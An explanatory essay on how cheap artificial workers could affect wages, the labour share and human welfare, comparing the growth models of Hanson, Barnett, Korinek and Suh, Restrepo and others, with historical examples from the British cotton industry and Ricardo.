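# What cheap artificial workers would do to wages, economic stability and the value placed on human life

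## How wages are set, and what changes when workers can be manufactured

An artificial worker is an AI system, with or without a robot body, that can do a job in place of a person. Most machines do only part of a job. A tractor pulls the plough and a spreadsheet does the sums, but a person does the rest. Full automation is the limiting case, in which machines can do every kind of paid work at a finite cost. Employers who needed more staff could then order robots from a factory or rent AI systems from a data centre, and people looking for work would compete with them. Economists have argued for about two hundred years over how such competition would affect pay. The argument also covers economic stability, because workers are also customers, and the value that societies place on human life. Most of the answers start from the standard account of how wages are set.

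### What one more worker adds

A bakery has one oven, and each loaf brings in $4 after the cost of ingredients. One baker makes ten loaves an hour. A second adds eight, because the two share the oven, a third adds six, and a fourth would add four. The extra output from one more unit of an input is called its marginal product, and here the marginal product of labour is worth $40, then $32, $24 and $16 an hour. If bakers in the town earn $24 an hour, the owner hires three, since a fourth would cost $24 and bring in $16. None of the three can get more than $24, because they do the same work and the owner loses only six loaves an hour if any one of them leaves.

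OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, gives the general rule that firms in a competitive market hire until the wage equals the value of the marginal product. The number of workers also affects the wage. If more bakers move to the town and all of them want work, the wage has to fall until bakeries find it worth hiring them. At $16, this bakery would hire a fourth baker.

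At a wage of $24 an hour, the three bakers together earn $72 an hour and make bread worth $96. The other $24 covers the oven, the premises and any profit. The oven is capital, which is equipment that has been produced and is used in production, such as computers and robots. The bakers receive 75 per cent of the bakery's income. The equivalent figure for a whole country is the labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital or land.

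Actual pay can fall short of this benchmark. A firm with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so an extra worker is worth less to it. In OpenStax's example, the third worker is worth $8 to a competitive firm and $4 to a firm with market power. Workers who cannot bargain may also receive little of the value they add.

### Machines that help and machines that replace

If the owner buys a second oven, the fourth baker might add seven loaves instead of four. Those loaves are worth $28, so the owner would want to hire at $24. Ovens and bakers are complements, inputs that make each other more productive. When every bakery in the town buys ovens, the owners bid against each other for bakers and pay goes up.

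A machine that does everything a baker does, by contrast, is a perfect substitute for the baker, meaning that one can replace the other at a fixed rate, however much of each is in use. Suppose the machine's replacement cost, which covers building, financing and running it, is $16 an hour. The owner will then pay no human baker more than $16, and at that wage will use four workers, human or machine. The town gets more bread, but the human bakers' wages fall by a third, from $24 to $16. If artificial workers also make bread and everything else more than a third cheaper, $16 will buy more than $24 used to.

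The British cotton industry had both experiences within two generations. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and that machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Some hand spinners lost their living. But weaving still needed a person at a handloom, so cheap yarn made weavers' time more valuable, and many former spinners took up the loom. By some accounts, weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the good years before 1800.

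Then the power loom began to take over weaving. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its purchasing power more than halved. Crowding probably caused part of the fall, since almost anyone could enter the trade. The number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 over those years, to 240,000, while Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. But rival machines and rival weavers have the same effect on a weaver's marginal product, and for the question of artificial workers, that similarity matters more than how much of the fall each caused.

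Pay in Britain eventually rose enormously over two centuries of mechanisation. One reason is that machines took over some tasks and made those left to people more valuable, as they first did for the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the creation of new kinds of work that needed people. They find little of this before the railways of the 1830s and not much until after 1850, so a weaver who lost his trade in 1815 was unlikely to benefit from the recovery.

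### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and told the House of Commons that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 remains to pay wages the following year, down from £13,000.

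In this example the workers lose because the output of necessities halves. Ricardo also described a case where workers lose without such a fall. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food he gives fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that this would bring him a larger return. He replaces the fifty men with horses. Unless his income grows enough for him to employ the men as well as the horses, there are then more labourers than jobs.

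Ricardo argued that governments should not discourage machinery. He reasoned that inventions spread gradually, that cheaper goods let owners save more and later hire more, and that a country that discouraged machines would only drive its capital abroad. Capital that stayed at home would at least create some demand for labour, because people had to make and operate the machines. Full automation would remove that demand, because machines would do that work too. Ricardo recognised this possibility in a letter of June 1821, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor."

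Modern economists would make his point by distinguishing average from marginal product. Suppose the bakery installs an automatic line that makes 40 loaves an hour with one attendant. Output per worker rises from eight loaves an hour to 40, but a second attendant would add nothing, so the bakery needs one worker instead of three. Acemoglu and Johnson call the old belief that higher productivity raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". It depends on average and marginal product moving together. They often do, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, and automation tends to widen the gap between them.

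### A workforce that grows by investment

For a whole economy, a short formula shows what extra workers do to pay. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard one, in an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can stand in for people in every task:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is total output, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are fractions that measure how strongly output responds to each input. Under this formula, the wage is a × Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker.

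If, for example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, doubling the workforce alone raises output by about 52 per cent, so output per worker and the wage both fall by about 24 per cent. Doubling the equipment as well doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. This second case shows constant returns to scale, meaning that output grows in proportion when all the inputs that investment can expand grow together. Intuitively, a second Earth with the same people, tools and land would produce as much as the first.

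Land, however, is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. With exponents of 0.1 for land, 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, the wage falls by about 7 per cent each time the numbers of workers and machines both double. Ten doublings halve the wage, unless better technology makes up the loss.

Barnett finds this pattern in history before the Industrial Revolution. Farmland was scarce and methods improved slowly. When times were good, the population grew, more people worked the same land, and wages fell back toward the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. If wages fell below that level, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who described this process in 1798. The pattern ended when innovation began to outpace population growth.

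In this arithmetic, a machine that can do every task counts as an extra person and adds to L. The number of human workers depends on births, and a child takes nearly twenty years to become a worker, whereas the number of artificial workers depends on investment. This difference is central to the growth model in Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Companies will keep building artificial workers as long as each one earns more than it costs, and as fast as suppliers can deliver chips, robots and power. Barnett points out that the world's stock of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

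Artificial workers could also lower the floor under wages. In a human-only economy, pay can't stay below subsistence for long because hunger shrinks the workforce. An artificial worker needs only energy and upkeep. If those cost less than a person's food, competition can hold pay below what a person needs without shrinking the workforce. People could not escape this by moving into new kinds of work, the way they did in the nineteenth century, because under full automation machines can do the new tasks too.

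Wages could still rise or fall. Artificial workers could also build factories and do research, which raises K and A in the formula and pushes pay up. The outcome depends on whether the number of workers, K or A grows fastest, and for how long.

### Pay, income and the worth of a life

Karel Čapek (1923) introduced the name "robot" for artificial workers in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which first came out in Czech in 1920. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the name to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Serfdom and slavery are also the closest historical precedents for a cheap substitute for free workers. In the play, a robot sells for $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Factories that do not buy robots will go out of business. The company's builder objects that every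 worker in the world will lose their job. The general manager agrees, but replies that goods will be practically free, that poverty will end, and that man will no longer be "a machine and a device for production."

The builder is talking about wages, and the manager about income and human dignity. A wage is the price of work, and it depends on what one more worker adds to output. Income is everything a person receives to live on, including dividends, rent, public benefits and gifts. Barnett says explicitly that his forecast covers only wages, and that people could live well on dividends, state support or charity even if an hour of their work would not buy a meal. The worth of a life is separate from both wages and income. It is a moral and legal standing that shows in what other people will do to protect that life. A retired teacher, for example, earns no wage but has income from a pension,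 and an ambulance still comes when she calls.

These can still influence one another. Most households live mainly on what they earn, so a fall in wages cuts their income unless something replaces the lost pay. A government or employer that needs people's work has a practical reason to keep them healthy, but that reason weakens as the work loses value. Čapek was pessimistic on this point. In Jordan's reading, the play makes industrial productivity the measure of worth, and by that measure the robots win. They kill every human being except the builder, whom they spare because he was a worker.

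### Four views of what follows

Barnett thinks wages will probably fall in the long run toward the cost of an artificial worker, and below what a person needs to live. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also ties a person's pay to the cost of replicating their work, and expects it to settle near or below the cost of the compute that could do the same job. But Restrepo expects average pay to be higher than it was before full automation, even as labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. Barnett's pessimism depends on a factor in fixed supply, such as land, which Restrepo's model does not include.

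The other two views concern profits and sales. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, starts from the Marxian premise that only human labour creates new value. Song concludes that near-complete automation would drive both surplus value, which is the value workers produce beyond their own wages, and the rate of profit toward zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that a firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in spending. They conclude that competing firms keep automating even after it has begun to harm them all.

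## The case that wages fall to the cost of an artificial worker

A baker cannot earn more than the cost of replacing them with a machine that bakes equally well. If such machines existed for every job, the same limit would apply to everyone's pay and would fall as the machines got cheaper. Hanson announced a growth model based on this idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), and the full report followed in 2001. In the model, pay falls because investors make ordinary decisions to get the best return on their money.

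### What investors will build

Hanson uses the same kind of formula for output as Barnett, with an added term for computers:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y and A are output and technology, as before. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help people do their jobs, and K is all other capital, in which Hanson includes people's education. Labour, L, is now the sum of human workers and machine workers, which are perfect substitutes. A machine worker and a unit of ordinary computing cost the same to buy, and this price falls every year.

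Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest that the money would have earned, and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. The computer has to earn enough each year to cover both:

yearly earnings = price × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

Suppose a computer that can do a person's job costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. The computer has to earn about $40,000 a year to cover interest and the fall in its price. If people earn $30,000 for the same work, nobody builds machine workers, because ordinary computers are a better investment. While that is the case, wages are a fixed fraction of output per person, so they rise as the economy grows.

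Once the wage reaches $40,000, machine workers are worth building. Each new one adds to L and lowers the marginal product of labour. Investors build whichever earns more, machine workers or ordinary computers, and this arbitrage keeps the earnings of both at $40,000. A person does the same work as a machine worker, so a person also earns $40,000. Two years later, a computer costs $50,000 and needs to earn only $20,000. Investors build machine workers until each earns $20,000, and the human wage falls to the same level. After four years it is $10,000. Hanson measures prices in units of output, so these are falls in what a wage can buy.

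Higher interest rates would only delay the fall in wages. If the rate in this example jumped from 5 to 45 per cent, a machine worker would have to earn about $80,000 instead of $40,000, which would put off the decline by two years. Interest rates would have to keep rising quickly to prevent the decline.

In Hanson's model, machine workers make the whole economy grow about ten times as fast. He sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. Before machine workers are worth building, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because births no longer limit the workforce and because computers, the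 input whose price falls fastest, take over labour's exponent, which raises their own from 0.02 to 0.27. Output can double every 18 months while pay halves every two years because the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker, human or machine, falls.

The model exaggerates the speed of change by assuming that investors can build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out. Hanson also cited a projection from historical trends, with wide uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every year or two from around 2025. That date has passed without any such change. The wage result requires machines that can do the work, machine prices that keep falling and interest rates that do not keep climbing, but it does not depend on the date or on growth of 45 per cent.

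### When machines take over one job at a time

Hanson also worked through a gradual version, in which people outperform machines by a different ratio in each job and machines first take the jobs where that ratio is smallest. The human wage then equals a machine's earnings multiplied by the ratio in the next job machines would take. If people are three times as productive as a machine in that job, they earn three times as much as the machine does.

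As machines advance, people move into jobs where their margin over machines is larger, which can keep wages rising for a long time even as machines get cheaper. But if that margin has an upper limit, moving eventually stops helping, and wages then fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can go on rising if the margin has no limit and grows quickly enough from job to job. Machines could take over jobs quickly. In one example, the human margin is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale as in a job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years.

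Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, credit Hanson, among others, with the observation that rising wages would be enough to make employers buy machine workers, even if the machines never got cheaper. If a robot that can do any job always costs $1 million, employers will still buy it once human pay is high enough. Pay after that depends on how fast robots improve, and it falls if they improve much faster than technology in general.

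Newer models contain the same link between pay and machine prices. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026)—

a model with several kinds of worker—the people whom AI can replace earn exactly the price of AI throughout the transition. Once AI is the cheaper input, the replaceable workers in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* all move into building it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds a point about the owners. When each unit of AI capital does the work of a fixed number of people, adding more of it lowers the rent that each unit earns along with the wage. Owners can still come out ahead, because they can own more machines, whereas a worker has only so many hours to sell.

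### A race between automation and investment

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the long rise in wages by what was scarce in each period. In the Malthusian economy, land was scarce, and one more person was, in purely economic terms, dispensable. In the industrial age, capital grew much faster than the number of workers, so labour became scarce, and both output and wages in advanced countries grew about twentyfold. With AGI and capable robots, investors could multiply labour too, and Korinek sees no reason why labour should keep that special status.

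Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how the change might unfold. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computation each one takes. In their model, people can do all the tasks, and machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity that rises as computing power grows. The economy needs the whole range of tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

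Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 people, and machines that can do as much work as 1,000 people. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, they supply the equivalent of 20 workers for each, while the other 50 tasks get two people each. Human work is the bottleneck, so it earns far more than machine work. If machines can do 80 tasks, each of the remaining 20 gets five people. If they can do 91, each of the last nine gets about eleven people, and each machine task gets the equivalent of about eleven workers. Human work is then no scarcer than machine work, so a person earns the same as a machine doing one person's work.

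Korinek and Suh calculate wages for an economy with these proportions, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They start to fall at about 83 per cent, and by the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, wages have lost about 85 per cent of their value. Wages collapse even though there are still tasks that no machine can do, because there are too many people for those tasks.

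Investment pushes wages up by making the work left to people more valuable. If the machines in this economy could do the work of 3,000 people instead of 1,000, human work would stay scarce until machines could do about 97 of the 100 tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to offset automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

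| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete; output growth reaches 18 per cent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse in about year 3, and fast growth starts sooner |
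| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all of them | Wages collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The optimistic scenario at the top requires both an endless supply of complex work for people and automation slow enough for investment to keep up. In the bout-of-automation scenario, people always have some tasks that machines can't do, but wages still collapse for several years because machines become able to do many tasks before there is enough capital to make the remaining tasks scarce.

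A shortage of raw materials can also make wages collapse. Korinek and Suh rerun their business-as-usual scenario with a mineral in fixed supply that accounts for 10 per cent of income. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a person earns no more than a machine, even though machines still cannot do some tasks. However, if machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough for wages to start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not model the two effects together.

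In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would be giving up almost all the output it could have had.

### Where the wage settles

The starting values that Korinek and Suh use imply that wages in both AGI scenarios end up about 64 per cent below their initial level. In *The Ambiguous Effect of Full Automation on Wages*, Trammell calls the calculation behind such figures misguided. He says Korinek and Suh fit a standard formula to today's economy by choosing two numbers, one for how easily capital can replace labour and one for capital's weight in production. They then raise the first number until capital and labour are perfect substitutes, and keep the second fixed. They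 could equally have kept the difference between the two numbers fixed, which would have raised capital's weight too and led to a different wage. Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies the choice.

This is a serious problem for the figure of 64 per cent, but less so for the argument behind it. Once machines can do everything and are no scarcer than people, a person still earns what an equivalent machine earns. But the model does not establish how much equipment it takes to replace one person, so it cannot show whether those earnings would be a third of today's wage or three times as much. Restrepo accepts the same link between human and machine earnings, yet expects average pay to rise. The objection matters less for Hanson's result, which concerns the direction of pay. If machine workers keep getting cheaper after investors first build them, pay falls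 too, whatever the initial cost.

### A partial version by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, covers a much shorter period. It separates cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, from all others. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay is then 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations, 34 per cent higher in other occupations and about 10 per cent higher on average. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

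Cognitive pay falls by only 11.5 per cent partly because employers are slow to cut it, and many cognitive workers lose their jobs instead. If pay were fully flexible, it would fall by 42 per cent. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid advances in robotics, so electricians and builders become scarcer relative to everything else and their pay rises. If robots could do that work too, electricians and builders would lose this protection.

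The average wage also depends on how readily investors supply capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, a 1 per cent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 per cent. If supply increases by only 1 per cent, the average wage is 9 per cent lower than without AI, and if capital is available without limit at the usual return, the average wage is 30 per cent higher. More investment raises wages in this scenario because much of the work still needs people. In Hanson's model, once machine workers are worth building, more investment also adds machines that compete with people for every job.

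A fall in wages could last for most people's working lives even if it eventually reverses. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Berg, Buffie and Zanna compared several views of how automation might change the labour market. In their main model, real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, but the recovery can easily take generations.

### How low the floor could be

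Hanson's model allows for wages below human subsistence, and Barnett's forecast centres on this possibility, though his argument depends on the period. In the first decades after AGI, the danger is that artificial workers multiply faster than other capital, but he thinks faster innovation may well keep wages level or rising for many years.

He is more pessimistic about the long run, because he thinks technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress therefore has to slow eventually. After that, new inventions would no longer make up for the limited supply of land and energy, and wages would fall.

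Barnett describes how this fall in wages could leave people unable to feed themselves. Land and the materials in it can support computers as well as crops. Enough machines would push up the price of land, and therefore of food. A person's wage might then no longer buy enough to eat, even though it would still cover the running costs of a machine.

An artificial worker could cost far less to run than a person needs to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine that did a person's work on the same power would use 24 cents' worth of electricity a day, and hardly anyone could eat for that. Barnett expects machines to get more work out of each unit of energy than people do, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because they would not tire or lose concentration.

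However, electricity sets the floor only for machines that already exist. Machines wear out, and investors will not replace one unless the new machine can earn back what it costs to build. Over a longer period, the floor is therefore the full replacement cost, including chips, motors and financing. That cost could still be less than the price of a person's food and shelter, but cheap electricity alone would not bring it that low.

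In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He made these personal guesses after allowing for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and an early period in which few would trust AI systems with management. He does not think that comparative advantage, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, rules out wages this low. The 20-year forecast is harder to support than the 100-year one. Barnett believes that technology is still far from its physical limits, so such a fall in wages by 2045 would have to come mainly from artificial workers multiplying faster than other capital, and he thinks faster innovation could well offset the effect on wages.

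Barnett is nevertheless broadly optimistic that people could live well on other income. In Hanson's model too, income per person can rise rapidly while wages collapse, if people keep a constant share of all capital, including the machine workers. Korinek argues that a small share of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers whose labour has lost value. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Keeping their income on its former path would take transfers of about 9 per cent of output, roughly the size of American Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent. Barnett also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and might then be unable to earn a living by working.

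## The case that wages hold or rise

Full automation could also leave workers better paid. Restrepo bases this forecast on the value of the compute that people's work would save. Other economists point to comparative advantage, or to customers who will pay to deal with a person.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that engineers eventually learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. For physical jobs, he counts the energy machines use as part of compute. The compute needed for a job may be very large. An AI therapist, for example, might need enormous resources to make up for lacking a human touch.

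He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. An economy could still double its output without new novels, though people would miss them.

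In the model, machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where they are inefficient. Suppose machines run all the factories and people drive all the delivery vans. As compute grows, the factories can keep doubling their output, but the number of drivers stays the same. Goods pile up in warehouses, and one more delivery becomes so valuable that it is worth diverting compute to driving, however much compute driving takes. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so some of it may be left entirely to people.

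### Why people earn the value of the compute they save

Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (compute + compute equivalent of human skill)

Y is still total output, but A is now the output that one more unit of compute adds. The compute equivalent of a skill is the compute needed to match people who have that skill at whichever of their tasks requires the most compute. Supplementary work that machines don't do adds a further, limited amount.

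Suppose one unit of compute adds $10 an hour to output. Matching a nurse at nursing takes five units, and matching her at bookkeeping takes two. A hospital that hires her frees five units for other work, where they produce $50 an hour. Competition among employers pushes her pay up to that $50. As a bookkeeper she would free only two units and earn $20, so she stays in nursing. Even if machines are much faster than she is, she still earns $50 an hour as long as the compute that could replace her has other uses worth that much.

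People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than this limit. If matching a portrait painter takes five units of compute at $10 an hour each, a machine painter costs $50 an hour. Portrait painting stays entirely human only if painters earn less than that, since otherwise someone would automate it. In Restrepo's model, so many people are available for such work that their pay is too low to justify using compute instead. The work can provide steady jobs, but its pay can't grow with the economy.

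Barnett uses a formula that multiplies labour and capital. With an exponent of 0.6 for labour, halving the number of workers cuts output by about a third, however many machines there are. Restrepo adds labour and capital instead, so the economy loses only what those workers produced. Suppose all human skill together is equivalent to 1,000 units of compute. If data centres hold another 1,000 units, output is $20,000 an hour and workers earn half of it. If data centres hold 99,000 units, output is $1 million an hour and workers earn 1 per cent of it. Workers together earn $10,000 an hour in both cases, and the labour share falls toward zero only because total output grows.

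The share could become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even using the higher figure for the brain, that is more than 10²⁶ times the capacity of eight billion people. A 2023 estimate put the world's computing capacity far lower, at about 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. These comparisons are rough, because an AI system may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

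Pay collapses in Hanson's model and holds up in Restrepo's because the two economists assume different returns to scale. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent, and each new machine worker adds less than the one before. Restrepo assumes constant returns, so the output added by each extra unit of compute eventually settles at a fixed amount, and a person whose work saves a unit of compute keeps earning the value of that output.

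Wages can even grow if AI also does scientific research. In that version of the model, technology improves as compute expands, but ideas get harder to find. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent. Output then grows by 30 per cent a year. Restrepo's formula implies that wages grow by 10 per cent a year, because better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, which raises the value of the compute a worker saves. The labour share still goes to zero, since output grows faster than wages.

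### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to prove that workers gain as a group. In it, a thousand workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce move into a zone where people use only the methods they had before AGI, with no compute. Each worker produces $30 an hour, so together they produce $30,000 an hour.

Suppose these workers had been earning only $25 an hour outside. Their pay equals their marginal product, so the outside economy loses $25,000 of output an hour when they leave, and total output rises by $5,000 an hour. In a competitive economy, somebody would already have opened the zone and hired the workers at $26 to capture some of that gain. The average wage outside must therefore be at least $30, which is what people earned before AGI.

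The proof covers only the average wage, so a specialist whose skill used to be scarce can still lose a great deal if other people gain more. It also assumes that a small group can produce as much per person as a whole economy. A thousand people could hardly run their own steelworks, hospitals and railways, so a real zone would have to be much larger.

A more serious problem arises if production needs something besides people and compute. Suppose each worker's hour under the old methods produced goods worth $36, of which $6 paid for land and energy and $30 went to the worker. The zone has to pay the new prices for land and energy. If data centres and robot factories have pushed that cost from $6 to $20, the zone can pay its workers only $16 an hour. Employers outside can then also pay $16 without losing workers to the zone.

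Restrepo acknowledges this gap in the proof. He replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources cannot fall. In the example, the total is still $36, but landowners now get $20 of it instead of $6. This protects workers who own enough land, but not those who rent.

### Smooth and sudden transitions

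The path to full automation depends on whether compute or know-how is in short supply. If engineers know how to automate a job but compute is scarce, employers wait until there is enough of it. Suppose matching a translator takes $100 worth of compute an hour, and translators earn $40 an hour. As compute expands, each unit becomes less valuable, while translators' pay rises because the rest of the economy produces more and needs more translation. When the two figures meet at, say, $60, machines start to translate. Translators' pay then gradually follows the value of compute down to its long-run level.

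Most people can do more than one task, and in this kind of transition they first lose the one that takes the least compute to automate. Restrepo shows that their pay dips while they move to other tasks, then climbs again until machines take the next one. Total wages rise throughout.

If compute is already plentiful when someone finds an algorithm that can do a job, pay for that job can collapse suddenly. Matching a translator might take only $20 of compute an hour, if anyone knew how to do it. Until someone does, only translators can do this work, which the economy badly needs, and they might earn $90 an hour. When a working system appears, their pay drops to about $20. Other workers earn large premiums until machines can do their jobs too. Even total wages can fall for a time. Restrepo thinks the actual path could combine both patterns, and he considers how to help workers share these risks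 a central policy question.

### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that full automation would benefit today's workers. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas people today work with computers, and many earn more because of them. Suppose average pay would be $30 an hour without any automation, is $45 now, and would be $35 under full automation. Workers would then earn $10 an hour less than they do now, even though they would earn more than they would have without automation.

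These workers could not protect themselves by setting up a zone that kept today's methods. Those methods use compute, which the zone would have to rent at the new price, just as it would have to rent land. The zone could match today's wages if compute had become cheaper, but a new algorithm can make compute more expensive by giving it a more profitable use. Korinek and Suh's simulations start from an economy that already has machines, so they can show wages collapsing without contradicting Restrepo's proof.

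Pay also depends on which tasks machines take over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), by the economist David Autor and Thompson, compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work. The remaining work was more specialised, so fewer people could do it and pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder parts, which opened the job to more people and lowered pay. If AI takes over the most expert tasks first, wages could fall long before full automation.

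Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. A shortage of rare earth minerals could hold back growth, and Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could find replacements for materials, space and energy as well as labour. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, entertainment and education, which does not fit a model where everything expands in proportion. And workers may not receive their marginal product if great wealth gives the owners of AI companies overwhelming political power.

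Some work may be impossible to replace with any amount of compute. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, whom people watch because they are human. They do not think this matters much for growth, since output can keep rising as long as machines can do enough other work. But it could matter a lot for pay, because the cost of a machine does not limit what an athlete can earn.

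Finally, Restrepo assumes that compute grows, without modelling what it costs to build. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips for AI kept improving quickly for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If compute stays expensive, firms may keep employing people for many years in jobs that machines could do. That would delay both the fall in labour's share of income and the growth that Restrepo expects.

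### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He imagines a unit of compute that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute to see patients would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in medicine, even though the AI is five times better at it, and it makes more sense for the human to see the patients while the AI does the engineering.

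Barnett objects that the principle of comparative advantage does not determine how much people gain from such an arrangement. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that some of it is used to treat patients too. The human doctor does a fifth as much as a unit of compute, so she earns a fifth as much. If a unit of compute earns $1,000 an hour, she earns $200. If more data centres bring the rate for compute down to $50, she earns $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but she may not earn enough to live on.

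Comparative advantage can apply even if machines do some of the work in every job. Restrepo compares AI to a very large country that trades with a small one. The large country can keep making both goods, in which case its own costs set their prices. The small country gains by specialising, but it has to sell at those prices.

Smith does not expect plentiful compute to become cheap in the way Barnett fears. He argues that as AI produces more, people become richer and want more from it, so its best uses become more valuable. In a country with $10 million of output per person, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But this is a prediction about demand that comparative advantage does not guarantee. The value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level in Restrepo's basic model and keeps falling in Hanson's.

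The value of computation has fallen for most of the history of computing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Trammell described Moore's law as that value halving every 18 months. But Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better. That supports Smith's argument for now, but a few years of high prices cannot show what will happen if supply catches up with demand.

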